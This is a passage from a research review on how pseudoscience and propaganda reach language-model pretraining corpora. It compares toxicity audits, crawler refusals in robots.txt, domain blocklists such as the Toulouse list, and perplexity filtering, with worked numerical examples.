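| Ideological harm, toxic | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Ideological harm, topical | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content, toxic | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Toxic sexual content is much less common in the filtered corpora than in the raw crawl, but toxic ideological content is two to three times as common. The corpora draw on crawls from different years, so changes in the web itself may explain part of the rise in ideological content. If the three samples had come from the same pages before and after filtering, the figures would imply that FineWeb's filters kept toxic ideological pages at about three times the rate of other pages.

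Mendu and colleagues do suggest a mechanism: the quality filters of C4 and FineWeb tend to remove shopping pages, which are common in raw Common Crawl, and this leaves larger shares for news, health, law and social questions. Pages on these subjects include both false claims about health and politics and corrections of those claims. From Common Crawl to FineWeb, the toxic and topical shares both roughly tripled, and all three samples have a little over three topical pages for each toxic one. The filters appear to have kept more of the pages on certain subjects, with almost no difference between pages that promoted a false belief and pages that examined one. The percentages are small and rounded, so the two shares may have risen less evenly than they appear to have.

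The labels themselves contain many errors. To test the labelling prompt, two experts read 491 pages, 50 of which they judged to be toxic in the ideological category. GPT-4o found 57% of those, and 80% of the pages that it put in this class belonged there. If the same rates held across FineWeb, the true share would be

0.6% × 0.80 / 0.57 ≈ 0.8%

But the test set contained far more difficult pages than an ordinary sample would. Toxic pages are rare in the crawl, so false alarms could make up more of the pages the model flagged there, and the true share could be lower than 0.6%. If these pages are of average length, 0.6% of FineWeb is about 90 billion tokens, more than half the size of C4.

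None of these audits gives an overall share for pseudoscience pages or content farms in any corpus. The closest figure is the 0.2% to 0.6% from Mendu and colleagues, but its category also includes political content. Misinformation and bias together account for 46% of the category's toxic pages across the three samples, which would be about 0.3% of FineWeb's pages, and bias is not pseudoscience either. The category is also too narrow, because its definition refers to malice and indoctrination, and a polite article in which a shop recommends alkaline water for the joints might pass as safe. The scheme does not cover content farms, since a dull article on lawnmowers, for example, does no ideological harm.

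A search index can find particular claims that a sample would miss. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built one for text that the Swiss AI project had prepared for its language model. Most of their searches were for slurs and obscene words, but they also searched for misinformation phrases that ChatGPT had generated. They looked for these phrases in three of the 95 parts of a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, whose pages a classifier had already rated as at least somewhat educational.

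Nine of the highest-ranked results for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" have been published, and at least two of them promote the claim. One cites a researcher who links vaccines to autism, and the other claims that Japanese data prove the connection. Several of the rest reject it, including a parenting site's answer to worried readers and a genetics blog's account of a court ruling. Another result comes from Infowars, a site notorious for conspiracy theories, but its text is an Associated Press report on the court case, so a rating of the whole site would have misjudged that page.

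These results show that anti-vaccine pages are in the corpus, but not how many. The search engine ranks pages mainly by how often the search words occur in them, with adjustments for rare words and long pages. It doesn't distinguish pages that claim vaccines cause autism from pages that explain why they don't, and both can repeat the same words equally often. Even a complete count of hits would therefore include both kinds. To estimate the number of anti-vaccine pages, someone would have to draw a random sample of the hits and read them.

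Estimates depend heavily on the method, even for categories easier to measure than pseudoscience. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a study by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2%. Luccioni and Viviano used keyword lists, while Mendu and colleagues assessed whether a page promoted hatred or merely reported it. Because two careful teams reached figures that differ by a factor of ten or more, a single figure for pseudoscience would deserve little trust until someone had repeated the measurement with another method.

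### A check against exam answers

The only direct check of facts among these studies is the one behind the report by Mohri and colleagues that Common Crawl contains no large amounts of convincing but false text. They used four subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. For the exam questions, they searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5-mini judge each page. It could support the correct answer, refute it, be related without doing either, or be unrelated. These are the average numbers of pages in each class:

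| Subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Most of the pages in the table take no position on the question. In the three science subjects, pages that support the right answer outnumber those that contradict it by between 12 and 16 to one, so 6% to 8% of the pages that take a position are wrong. In world religions, the search found no pages contradicting the right answer.

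The larger difficulty is the choice of subjects. Exam questions in college biology or medical genetics mostly concern matters such as cell division, for which there is no market in rival accounts, unlike nutrition, cancer treatment, vaccines and back pain, for which that market is large. The search method adds to the problem. Mohri and colleagues chose subjects such as world religions because their very rare keywords make relevant pages easy to find, but pseudoscience pages often rely on everyday words such as "water", "energy" and "natural". A page that claims alkaline water cures arthritis would probably match none of the exam's keywords, so it could not count against the crawl.

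The judge was also a language model, which may rate a false statement as true because it learned that statement in its own training. The check covers the raw crawl, so it is evidence about s, not about what remains after filtering. Mohri and colleagues call it "a very brief study" and expect some rare cases in which a model trained on the full crawl learns inaccuracies. The check is reasonable evidence that the web mostly agrees with textbooks on textbook questions, but it provides little evidence about the subjects where pseudoscience is common.

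For those subjects, the share of false pages within the subject matters more than their share of the whole corpus. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter keeps false pages at twice the rate of true ones. In college biology, where about 6% of the pages that take a side are wrong, the wrong share would rise to 11%, and most would still be right. If 40% of such pages about a fashionable remedy were wrong, the same filter would raise the share to 57%, so most of those remaining would be false. Both subjects might be tiny parts of a corpus whose overall share of pseudoscience looks negligible.

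Mohri and colleagues arrive at the same ratio in a simplified mathematical model that treats a trained model's answer as a vote among training documents, weighted by their similarity to the question. If some of the relevant documents are wrong, a filter improves the answer if and only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong documents than of the right ones (a/b < 1). Where nearly all the documents are already right, even a very good filter can improve the answer only slightly. A very strict filter can also do harm in this model, because it may delete almost every document that has the right answer.

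### Known pages in the crawl and in a model

Another approach is to start with pages that have already been identified and trace how far they get toward a model's training text. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence operations. These pages are propaganda rather than pseudoscience, but they reach models by the same path.

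By November 2025 Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the English-language site of the pro-Russian Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab thinks the crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable. Each monthly crawl holds around two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up only about one page in 50,000.

DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda pages to distort what models say about matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible because, as with fashionable remedies, a few thousand pages may be most of what exists on an obscure claim. DFRLab had no suitable model for testing this prediction, because the training text of the one it used ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

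That model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has had pretraining but no fine-tuning. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model was about two generations old by the time of the audit, but companies rarely release base models of that size. The researchers tried it on text from before the cutoff:

- RT published an article in January 2023 that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
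- Common Crawl also archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. The model did not reproduce any of the articles that DFRLab tried.
- Many sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl does not run. The archived pages that DFRLab examined had no article text, and the model did not reproduce any of it. But press releases on the same network were ordinary pages, and the model completed one of them, about a Chinese state television documentary, nearly verbatim.

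The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on that text, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long article by chance. The source of the copy is uncertain, since other sites may have reprinted the article and Meta may have collected it without Common Crawl. The repeated archiving is a likely explanation for the memorisation, because a pipeline that removes duplicates within each crawl separately, as FineWeb's does, can keep one copy from every crawl in which the page appears.

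The failed test is weak evidence that Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger pages. Models mostly reproduce passages that appear many times in their training text. If each article appeared only once or twice, the model might have learned some of the claims and none of the exact wording, and the test would have given the same result. DFRLab's general conclusion from the test, that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data, is certainly correct, since Meta removes duplicates and scores pages for quality.

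Researchers can measure retention directly in an open corpus. Dividing the number of archived copies of the RT article in FineWeb by the number in Common Crawl gives the article's retention rate. The same calculation for a list of pseudoscience pages and a random sample of other pages from the same crawls would give a retention rate for each group. The pseudoscience list could start from the two public lists of problem sites that Loth and colleagues merged, once someone had picked out the pseudoscience sites.

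## Selection by website: crawler refusals and blocklists

Pages can be excluded from a corpus by their address, before any filter is applied to their text. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away, and corpus builders can drop every page from the sites on a blocklist. Reputable news sites now refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and the blocklist used for several open corpora consists almost entirely of pornographic sites. Selection by address therefore does little to keep pseudoscience out and may remove some of the text that contradicts it.

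### How a site refuses a crawler

Website owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a domain that a crawler is supposed to read before it copies anything else. The convention dates from 1994. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles away from GPTBot, the crawler with which OpenAI collects training text, needs two lines:

    User-agent: GPTBot
    Disallow: /

The slash stands for the whole site. A path such as /archive/ would block only that part, and an asterisk in place of "GPTBot" would apply the rule to every crawler. Compliance is voluntary, and crawlers may assume that they can copy everything if a site has no such file.

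Site owners have to know what each crawler does. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot, so a site that refuses only OpenAI's GPTBot can still end up in open corpora built from Common Crawl. OpenAI has another crawler, ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. Klonick and DiResta (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew* that the sources a model learned from are not necessarily the ones it looks up. A newspaper can be missing from a model's training text and still appear in its search results.

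Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6% disallowed GPTBot and 9.5% disallowed CCBot, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% disallowed GPTBot. Only 4.0% of shopping sites did, so supplement shops that publish articles on topics such as alkaline water probably allow it.

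Reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) grade news outlets for political leaning and factual accuracy. Of 3,668 outlets rated by MBFC, 34.2% refused GPTBot. The figure was 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% for those rated mixed and 3.7% for those rated low. Politically neutral outlets refused most often (58.0%), followed by left-leaning (19.6%) and right-leaning ones (4.1%).

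Sorting sites by the political leaning of their audience gave a similar pattern. Other researchers had scored some 15,000 domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Of the domains that both sides shared, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those with a strongly one-sided audience. This gap is new, since in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the two groups refused CCBot about equally often, at 2.6% and 3.0%.

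Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, more directly compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They also relied on MBFC, and their misinformation group includes sites it labels "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience", so the group is closer to pseudoscience pages than a general sample of news would be. They looked for 63 AI crawlers by name.

| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
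|---|---|---|
| Working sites with a valid robots.txt | 3,179 of 3,299 | 493 of 672 |
| Of those, refuse at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Refuse GPTBot (May 2025) | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Refuse CCBot (May 2025) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Turn away requests in ClaudeBot's name | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, and by January 2024, 50% did. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period to May 2025, and for most of that period the crawler they refused most often was Huawei's PetalBot. Popularity explains only part of the difference. The two groups refuse crawlers at similar rates among the 10,000 or so most visited sites, but their rates differ among less visited ones.

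The last row of the table concerns sites that return an error to unwanted visitors instead of relying on robots.txt. To detect this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage several times, changing only the name they gave. When they used the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the request. When they used an older Anthropic name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites did. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also refused both in its robots.txt, so some misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Perhaps a hosting company or security service does the blocking for many of the others, without the owner having chosen it.

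Neither study explains why reputable sites refuse crawlers more often. A likely reason is that newspapers sell their text, while propagandists and sellers of remedies benefit when others copy theirs. The studies also support each other less than they seem to, because both took their ratings from MBFC. Neither study covered content farms, which may well behave differently from either group.

### Whether refusals make corpora worse

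When reputable publishers block crawlers, the share of misinformation in web corpora could rise. The retention formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file and all sites were the same size, a new crawl at the refusal rates of May 2025 would get about 98% of the working misinformation sites and 53% of the reputable ones. The ratio of misinformation to reputable news would rise by a factor of 0.98/0.53, or about 1.8. Whether this happens in practice depends on several factors, only some of which researchers have measured.

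Refusals in robots.txt affect the corpus only if crawlers obey them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two earlier studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe one of these studies as finding only moderate compliance, with some violations due to programs falsely using an AI crawler's name. In June 2024 news reports accused the search company Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt, and by the next month 26 sites in the sample had gone from partly admitting its crawler to refusing it altogether. Refusals probably keep most of a refusing site's new pages out of Common Crawl.

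Common Crawl applies a site's refusal only to new visits and keeps the pages it copied earlier. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens from before 2024 came from domains that were refusing Common Crawl by August 2025. A corpus built from many years of crawls therefore still holds a good deal of text from publishers that have since withdrawn. That text can help counter false claims about old remedies such as alkaline water, but not about cures invented after it was written.

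Some curators apply refusals retroactively. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual project that dropped from its web text every address whose site refused CCBot as of July 2024. The project also dropped sites with no robots.txt at all. This extra rule removes a larger share of misinformation sites than of reputable ones, which the developers may not have intended. About a quarter of the misinformation sites in the table have no valid file, compared with 4% of the reputable ones. At the rates of May 2025, the rule would reduce the shift in odds from a factor of about 1.8 to about 1.4.

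**Licences.** The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers have sold OpenAI a licence, so they admit its crawlers and refuse those of its competitors. This benefits OpenAI, a closed developer, but not open corpora. How much licensed text has gone into any model's training is not public.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu to exclude all documents from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the original corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished on other sites, which the original publisher's refusal doesn't cover.

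A quality classifier might compensate for the missing publishers by filtering the remaining sites more strictly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015 with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu. The share of text it rated educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But the classifier doesn't check whether a page is true, so the increase doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy.

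Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in its first release from 2020 to 0.26% in one from 2025. This drop of about 43% is close to the 47% that refusals alone would produce under the simple assumptions above. The match may be a coincidence, because the web and Common Crawl's priorities also changed in those five years. These outlets supplied so little of the text even in 2020 that the loss hardly changes the corpus as a whole. But it could matter a great deal for recent events and health scares, where news reports may be much of the text that exists.

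Their figures for partisan text are harder to use. They report that hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% of tokens and left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. These are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, since otherwise nearly half of FineWeb would come from hyperpartisan news. Using the Twitter scores, they found that hyperpartisan text rose modestly, from 27.7% to 31.0%, but in their discussion they give increases of 43.5% and 54.6% for the two sides. All of these figures show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

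Fan and colleagues tested how removing sites that refuse crawlers affects a model. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first used the full FineWeb-Edu, the second used a version without the sites that refuse crawlers, and the third used that version with 1,158 news publishers also removed. Their average scores on ten general tests were 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%, respectively. These tests may be too coarse to detect much. All three models scored about 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. The second model came out five points ahead on another test, which is probably noise.

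More specific tests did show losses. The model trained without sites that refuse crawlers was worse at judging statements altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues think newspaper articles help with this task. They also took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without these sites and trained it on another 100 billion. Including medical sites that refuse crawlers in the additional training raised its score on claims about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%, and on questions drawn from biomedical papers from 61.4% to 63.0%. A model trained on much less text showed no consistent gain.

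These differences are small and come from small models, but they occur in medicine and in resistance to false statements, where pseudoscience does harm. It is therefore plausible that refusals are making corpora worse on particular subjects, but the case that they are making corpora worse as a whole is weak. None of these studies checked whether text from recent crawls contains more false claims than text from older ones.

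### What existing blocklists contain

C4's makers used no list of sites, only rules applied to the text of each page. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use a blocklist from Toulouse that was originally made to control what pupils and students could see online.

Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) is a public collection of dozens of thematic lists. Fabrice Prigent, who maintains it, updates it two or three times a week with the help of both people and programs, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which used the adult list to flag pages in another open corpus, OSCAR. RefinedWeb's makers chose ten of the categories. Here are some of the lists as they stood in October 2024:

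| Category | Domains | Among RefinedWeb's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,642,992 | Yes |
| Phishing | 135,598 | Yes |
| Gambling | 5,661 | Yes |
| Dating | 4,262 | Yes |
| File hosting | 939 | Yes |
| "Agressif" (hate, racism) | 394 | Yes |
| Shopping | 36,880 | No |
| Press | 4,574 | No |
| "Fakenews" | 1,085 | No |
| Sects | 145 | No |
| Astrology | 29 | No |

RefinedWeb's other four blocklist categories cover chat sites, sites with some adult content, services for attacking websites, and licensed French gambling. None covers misinformation or pseudoscience. When the developers chose the categories, about 99% of the 4.6 million domains on the blocklist were in the adult category. By 2024 the same collection included a list of false news sites, which OpenWrt, free software for home routers, offers as a category users can block.

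RefinedWeb also deliberately excludes several good sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, the preprint archive arXiv and the biomedical database NCBI, to avoid duplicates when developers combine it with hand-picked collections. Anyone who trains a model on RefinedWeb alone therefore loses one of the best sources on arthritis but probably keeps text from supplement shops.

Penedo and colleagues applied the Toulouse list to FineWeb "to remove adult content". *FineWeb2* (2025) applies the same step to other languages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects any domain listed under any category. Taken literally, this rule would remove the false news sites, but also the press, recipe sites, sex education and sites listed as suitable for children. The step removed only 0.26% of the text, so the developers may have loaded only some of the categories.

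Dolma 3 also has a rule for excluding web addresses, and Ettinger and colleagues made a separate collection from sites they wanted to include. Their crawler started from manual lists of scientific, educational and general websites that people had judged valuable. They then ran a quality classifier over the pages and kept only the top 2.83%. Adding this text raised scores by about two points each on science questions, questions on other subjects, and mathematics. The gain can't be credited to the choice of sites alone, because the classifier also selected the pages. The small share it kept suggests that choosing good sites doesn't reliably yield useful pages.

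### Blocking sites by credibility

A developer could easily extend a blocklist to sites that regularly publish falsehoods. Looking up an address takes almost no computation, and the pipeline can then skip extracting and scoring the page. The compact version of CRED-1, the list of 2,672 problem sites, takes up 145 kilobytes. The method is also transparent, because a site's owner can find the entry and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a classifier's low score.

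The best reason to use a blocklist is that it removes a site's pages however well they are written. Natural News, a long-running site known for false health claims, had 22 reviewed claims in the fact-checking database that Loth and colleagues consulted, the third-highest number on their list. A single blocklist entry for naturalnews.com would remove all its articles, including any that a quality classifier would rate highly.

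A short blocklist would remove most of the pseudoscience in a crawl if a few hundred large sites supply most of it, but would miss nearly all of it if it comes mainly from small shops and private blogs. RefinedWeb shows that a few domains can matter a lot. It tested the Toulouse list on 832 million pages and matched 6 million of them, or 0.73%. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of the matched pages because each had thousands. Most of C4's text lies outside its thousand largest domains, which points towards small sites as the main source of pseudoscience, but nobody has counted pseudoscience pages by site.

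Small sites are also the ones raters overlook. MBFC concentrates on English-language media, and most of CRED-1's domains are in English, so a list that works tolerably for FineWeb would be of little use for FineWeb2.

Domains also change hands. An operator whose domain is on a list can buy another, and a purchased newspaper, such as those that Brown Brothers Media turned into content farms, keeps its good rating until someone reviews it. The Toulouse collection has a category of eight domains that have been "reaffected", which apparently means put to a new use. If list entries had dates, a curator could compare them with the address and crawl date that FineWeb-Edu stores for each document, then keep *Space Daily*'s old journalism and delete what came after the sale.

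Domain blocklists work poorly for shared hosts such as blogging platforms, where thousands of unrelated writers may use one domain. A curator who can block only the whole domain must either exclude every blog on it or keep the ones that promote pseudoscience. The RefinedWeb team found popular blogging platforms among the domains wrongly included in the Toulouse list and removed them from the list. On many platforms a curator can block a single blog's address instead, but then someone has to find and rate each blog.

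A developer must also decide whose ratings to trust. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that MBFC's labels rest on human judgement and may be subjective. Half the domains in CRED-1 are "mixed", meaning they publish some factual reporting along with biased or misleading content, so it is far from obvious what to block. Blocking only the fake, conspiracy and unreliable categories would shorten the blocklist to 1,235 domains. When its two source lists disagree about a site, CRED-1 uses the harsher label. That may be sensible for a browser warning, which a reader can ignore, but deletion from a corpus is final. A developer whose list blocked more sites on one political side than the other would also face accusations of bias, even if every entry were justified.

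One objection to credibility blocklists is that a model needs to have seen false claims to recognise them. If every page promoting alkaline water were removed, a model might not know what to say to a user who had heard about it. This worry seems overstated for well-known myths, because a hospital page that rejects a myth also repeats it, and a credibility blocklist would leave that page in. The worry is more serious for obscure claims that nobody has refuted. In Fan and colleagues' test with altered statements, a model got worse at spotting falsehoods when text from many reputable publishers was removed from its training data. This is slightly reassuring because it suggests that good sources contribute to this skill, but they didn't test the effect of removing unreliable sources.

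The most useful experiment would train two models that differ only in whether a credibility blocklist was used to filter their training text. The FineWeb developers trained over 70 small models to compare their processing steps, but they measured the benefit of the Toulouse list only in combination with the language filter and the text-filtering rules. Fan and colleagues removed sites whose robots.txt files refused crawlers, which took out more good publishers than bad ones. Neither team tested a list of low-credibility sites. The two studies of crawler refusals didn't either, since they trained no models.

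Scores on general benchmarks would probably not change in such an experiment. Removing 8% of FineWeb-Edu left the average score unchanged, and a list of one or two thousand sites would most likely remove far less. A blocklist should therefore do little harm to a model's general ability, so a developer risks little by trying one. To detect a benefit, the researchers would have to ask the models about claims that the blocked sites promote, including some that no remaining page refutes. They would also need to delete copies on other sites, or the second model would still be trained on many of the same articles.

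## Filtering by perplexity

Once a page has passed the address filters, a pipeline can score its text. A common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the page. Perplexity works well against keyword spam, but it depends on how familiar the wording is. A fluent article about detox water can therefore get a better score than an accurate post that a doctor typed in a hurry.

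### The formula

For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The expression in the outer brackets is the average loss that pretraining minimises. The exponential converts it into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, so a loss of 3.37 is a perplexity of 29.

Take the sentence "Alkaline water cures arthritis", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

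| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Alkaline | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| water | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cures | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| arthritis | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 16.12. Dividing by four gives 4.03, and exp(4.03) is about 56.

All water contains hydroxide, so "Alkaline water contains hydroxide" is true. If "contains" is as likely as "cures" was, but the rarer word "hydroxide" has a probability of only 0.002, the perplexity is 100. The true sentence gets the worse score because of one uncommon word. These probabilities are made up, but perplexity, like the loss, doesn't measure truth.

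### CCNet: resemblance to Wikipedia

The best-known perplexity filter is part of *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019), a pipeline that Facebook researchers built to extract clean text in many languages from Common Crawl. It scores text with a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, using counts of token sequences in Wikipedia. Many good phrases never appear in Wikipedia, so the model uses Kneser-Ney smoothing, which moves a little probability from seen sequences to unseen ones, guided by shorter sequences. The model is crude, but it runs quickly on ordinary processors.

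CCNet computes the perplexity of each paragraph, then splits the documents in each language into three equal parts, called the head, middle and tail, in order of increasing perplexity. Each language needs its own thresholds, partly because the models were trained on different amounts of Wikipedia text, with far more for English than for Gujarati.

Wenzek and colleagues tested the ranking by training word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on each part and using them to solve analogies between words. Accuracy was 77.9% for the English head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. Journalism and other well-written text was in the head, and keyword lists got high perplexity. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The researchers therefore deleted nothing based on the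 score and left that choice to users.

Many users have since chosen to delete text based on its perplexity. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024), named after software that runs n-gram models, lists half a dozen projects that did so and proposes pairing a "good" n-gram model with a "bad" one. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* describes a more modest use, throwing out badly scanned documents. For some French text, the developers kept only passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. The lower limit presumably removes repetitive text, where the next token is too easy to guess.

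### Four passages about alkaline water

Here are four invented passages. The scores are illustrative, not computed, and show a plausible order under a model trained on Wikipedia.

| Passage | Sound? | Illustrative perplexity | Likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam:** "detox water best price arthritis cure buy detox online cheap water joints" | No | 3,000 | Tail |
| **Detox article:** "Over time, toxins build up in the body. Alkaline water helps the liver to remove them, and many people find that their joints feel better within a few weeks." | No | 250 | Head |
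| **Physician's forum post:** "rheum here, pts ask abt alk water every wk. no decent RCTs in RA. pls dont stop ur mtx" | Yes | 1,500 | Tail |
| **Technical note:** "Unbuffered water, pH 9.5: [OH⁻] ≈ 32 µmol/L. Gastric juice, pH 1.5: [H⁺] ≈ 32 mmol/L, i.e. 1000× higher." | Yes | 1,100 | Tail |

The words in the spam are common, but hardly anyone writes "price arthritis cure buy", so a 5-gram model falls back on the frequencies of single words and predicts the text badly. The detox article consists of ordinary phrases such as "build up in the body" and "within a few weeks". Its claim about toxins is false, but the word "toxins" has no effect when the model predicts "better", because it is more than twenty words back and the model uses only the previous four words.

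The physician, a rheumatologist, says that no good trials support alkaline water for rheumatoid arthritis and asks patients to keep taking methotrexate, a standard drug for it. Nearly every abbreviation in the physician's text is rare in Wikipedia. The technical note explains, in symbols and fragments, that stomach acid would overwhelm the water's alkalinity. A filter that kept only the head would keep the detox article and drop both texts that contradict it.

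A false claim often depends on a single word, and perplexity averages over every word in a passage. Replacing one word in a 100-token passage with one that is ten times less likely raises the perplexity by a factor of 10^(1/100), or about 2.3%. In a 5-gram model the change also affects the next four tokens, but even if all five became ten times less likely, the rise would be only 12%. Abbreviations and typing errors throughout a post have a much larger effect.

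*The Dialect Tax* (2026) measured how much perplexity depends on the form of a text by comparing versions of the same texts under a range of language models. In one test set, the versions in Indian English typically had about four times the perplexity of those in standard American English, and the versions in Singapore English about five times. Randomly dropping 15% of characters multiplied perplexity by 12.5. The study did not use 5-gram models, but perplexity under one trained on Wikipedia would probably also rise. A perplexity filter may therefore discard sound health advice because of the variety of English it is written in.

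### Which part of the range to keep

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on the lowest-perplexity text gives the best model, as it would if low perplexity meant high quality. They used 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 crawl that had already been through simple filters. They scored the text with models of up to 52 billion parameters, selected text from the lowest, middle or highest part of the perplexity range, and trained a new small model on each selection.

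Training on the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results. Training on the middle half by perplexity gave the best, improving the new model's perplexity on unseen text by 0.97% over training on everything. The middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. In a separate comparison, a scorer trained on Wikipedia worked slightly better than one trained on Common Crawl, but the best choice was still the middle 70% of the range rather than the text most like Wikipedia.

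A gain of 1% is small, and the measure is flawed here because the unseen text came from the same crawl. A model that predicted the crawl's pseudoscience pages well would have scored better.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used question-answering tasks instead. They trained a scorer with 125 million parameters on a random part of a corpus, scored the rest, and trained models with a billion parameters on half of that. They did this for the Pile and for Dolma, which is mostly web pages and is the predecessor of Dolma 3. The models' scores are averages over 33 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

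| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the half with the lowest perplexity was again the worst choice, but the best choice depended on the corpus. Filtering also improved models with three billion parameters, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. Training the smaller model for five times as long nearly halved its gain on Dolma, from 1.51 to 0.84. Models trained on the best selections answered more questions correctly than models trained on the unfiltered corpus, but were worse at predicting unseen text from that corpus. This casts doubt on the measure that Marion and colleagues relied on.

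The selection also changed the mix of text in the corpus. In the Pile, keeping the half with the highest perplexity nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of biomedical papers, physics and mathematics preprints, and code by at least a factor of three. The scorer had been trained on the Pile, so the papers, preprints and code were presumably easy for it to predict. A technical note can therefore fall into the high-perplexity tail under a model trained on Wikipedia and into the lowest-perplexity part under a model trained on scientific papers, and a developer may discard it in either case.

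Replacing medical papers with web pages seems likely to weaken a model's knowledge of health, though the experiment can't confirm this. One of the 33 tasks consisted of 219 true-or-false questions about common misconceptions, but Ankner and colleagues averaged its score with those of five other tests of world knowledge.

Low-perplexity text has done better in other experiments. Li and colleagues scored pages with a model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers and kept those with low perplexity. This raised the average score on their set of tasks from 27.5 to 29.0, while their trained classifier reached 30.2. One explanation is that a model trained on the crawl itself gives low perplexity to typical or repetitive text, while a model trained on chosen sources gives it to text that resembles those sources. The result from the Wikipedia scorer in the 2023 experiment doesn't fit this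 explanation neatly, but that experiment also measured success differently.

### Retests and replacements since 2025

Low-perplexity filtering is now often a baseline for newer methods, as in *Predictive Data Selection* (2025). *DataMan* (2025) compared models trained on the lowest-perplexity text, the highest-perplexity text and a uniform random sample. The random sample gave the lowest, and so best, perplexity on unseen text (10.75), followed by the highest-perplexity text (11.34) and the lowest-perplexity text (16.04). Training on the lowest-perplexity text gave worse results even on unseen Wikipedia text. This comparison again used perplexity to judge the trained models, which has the drawback already described.

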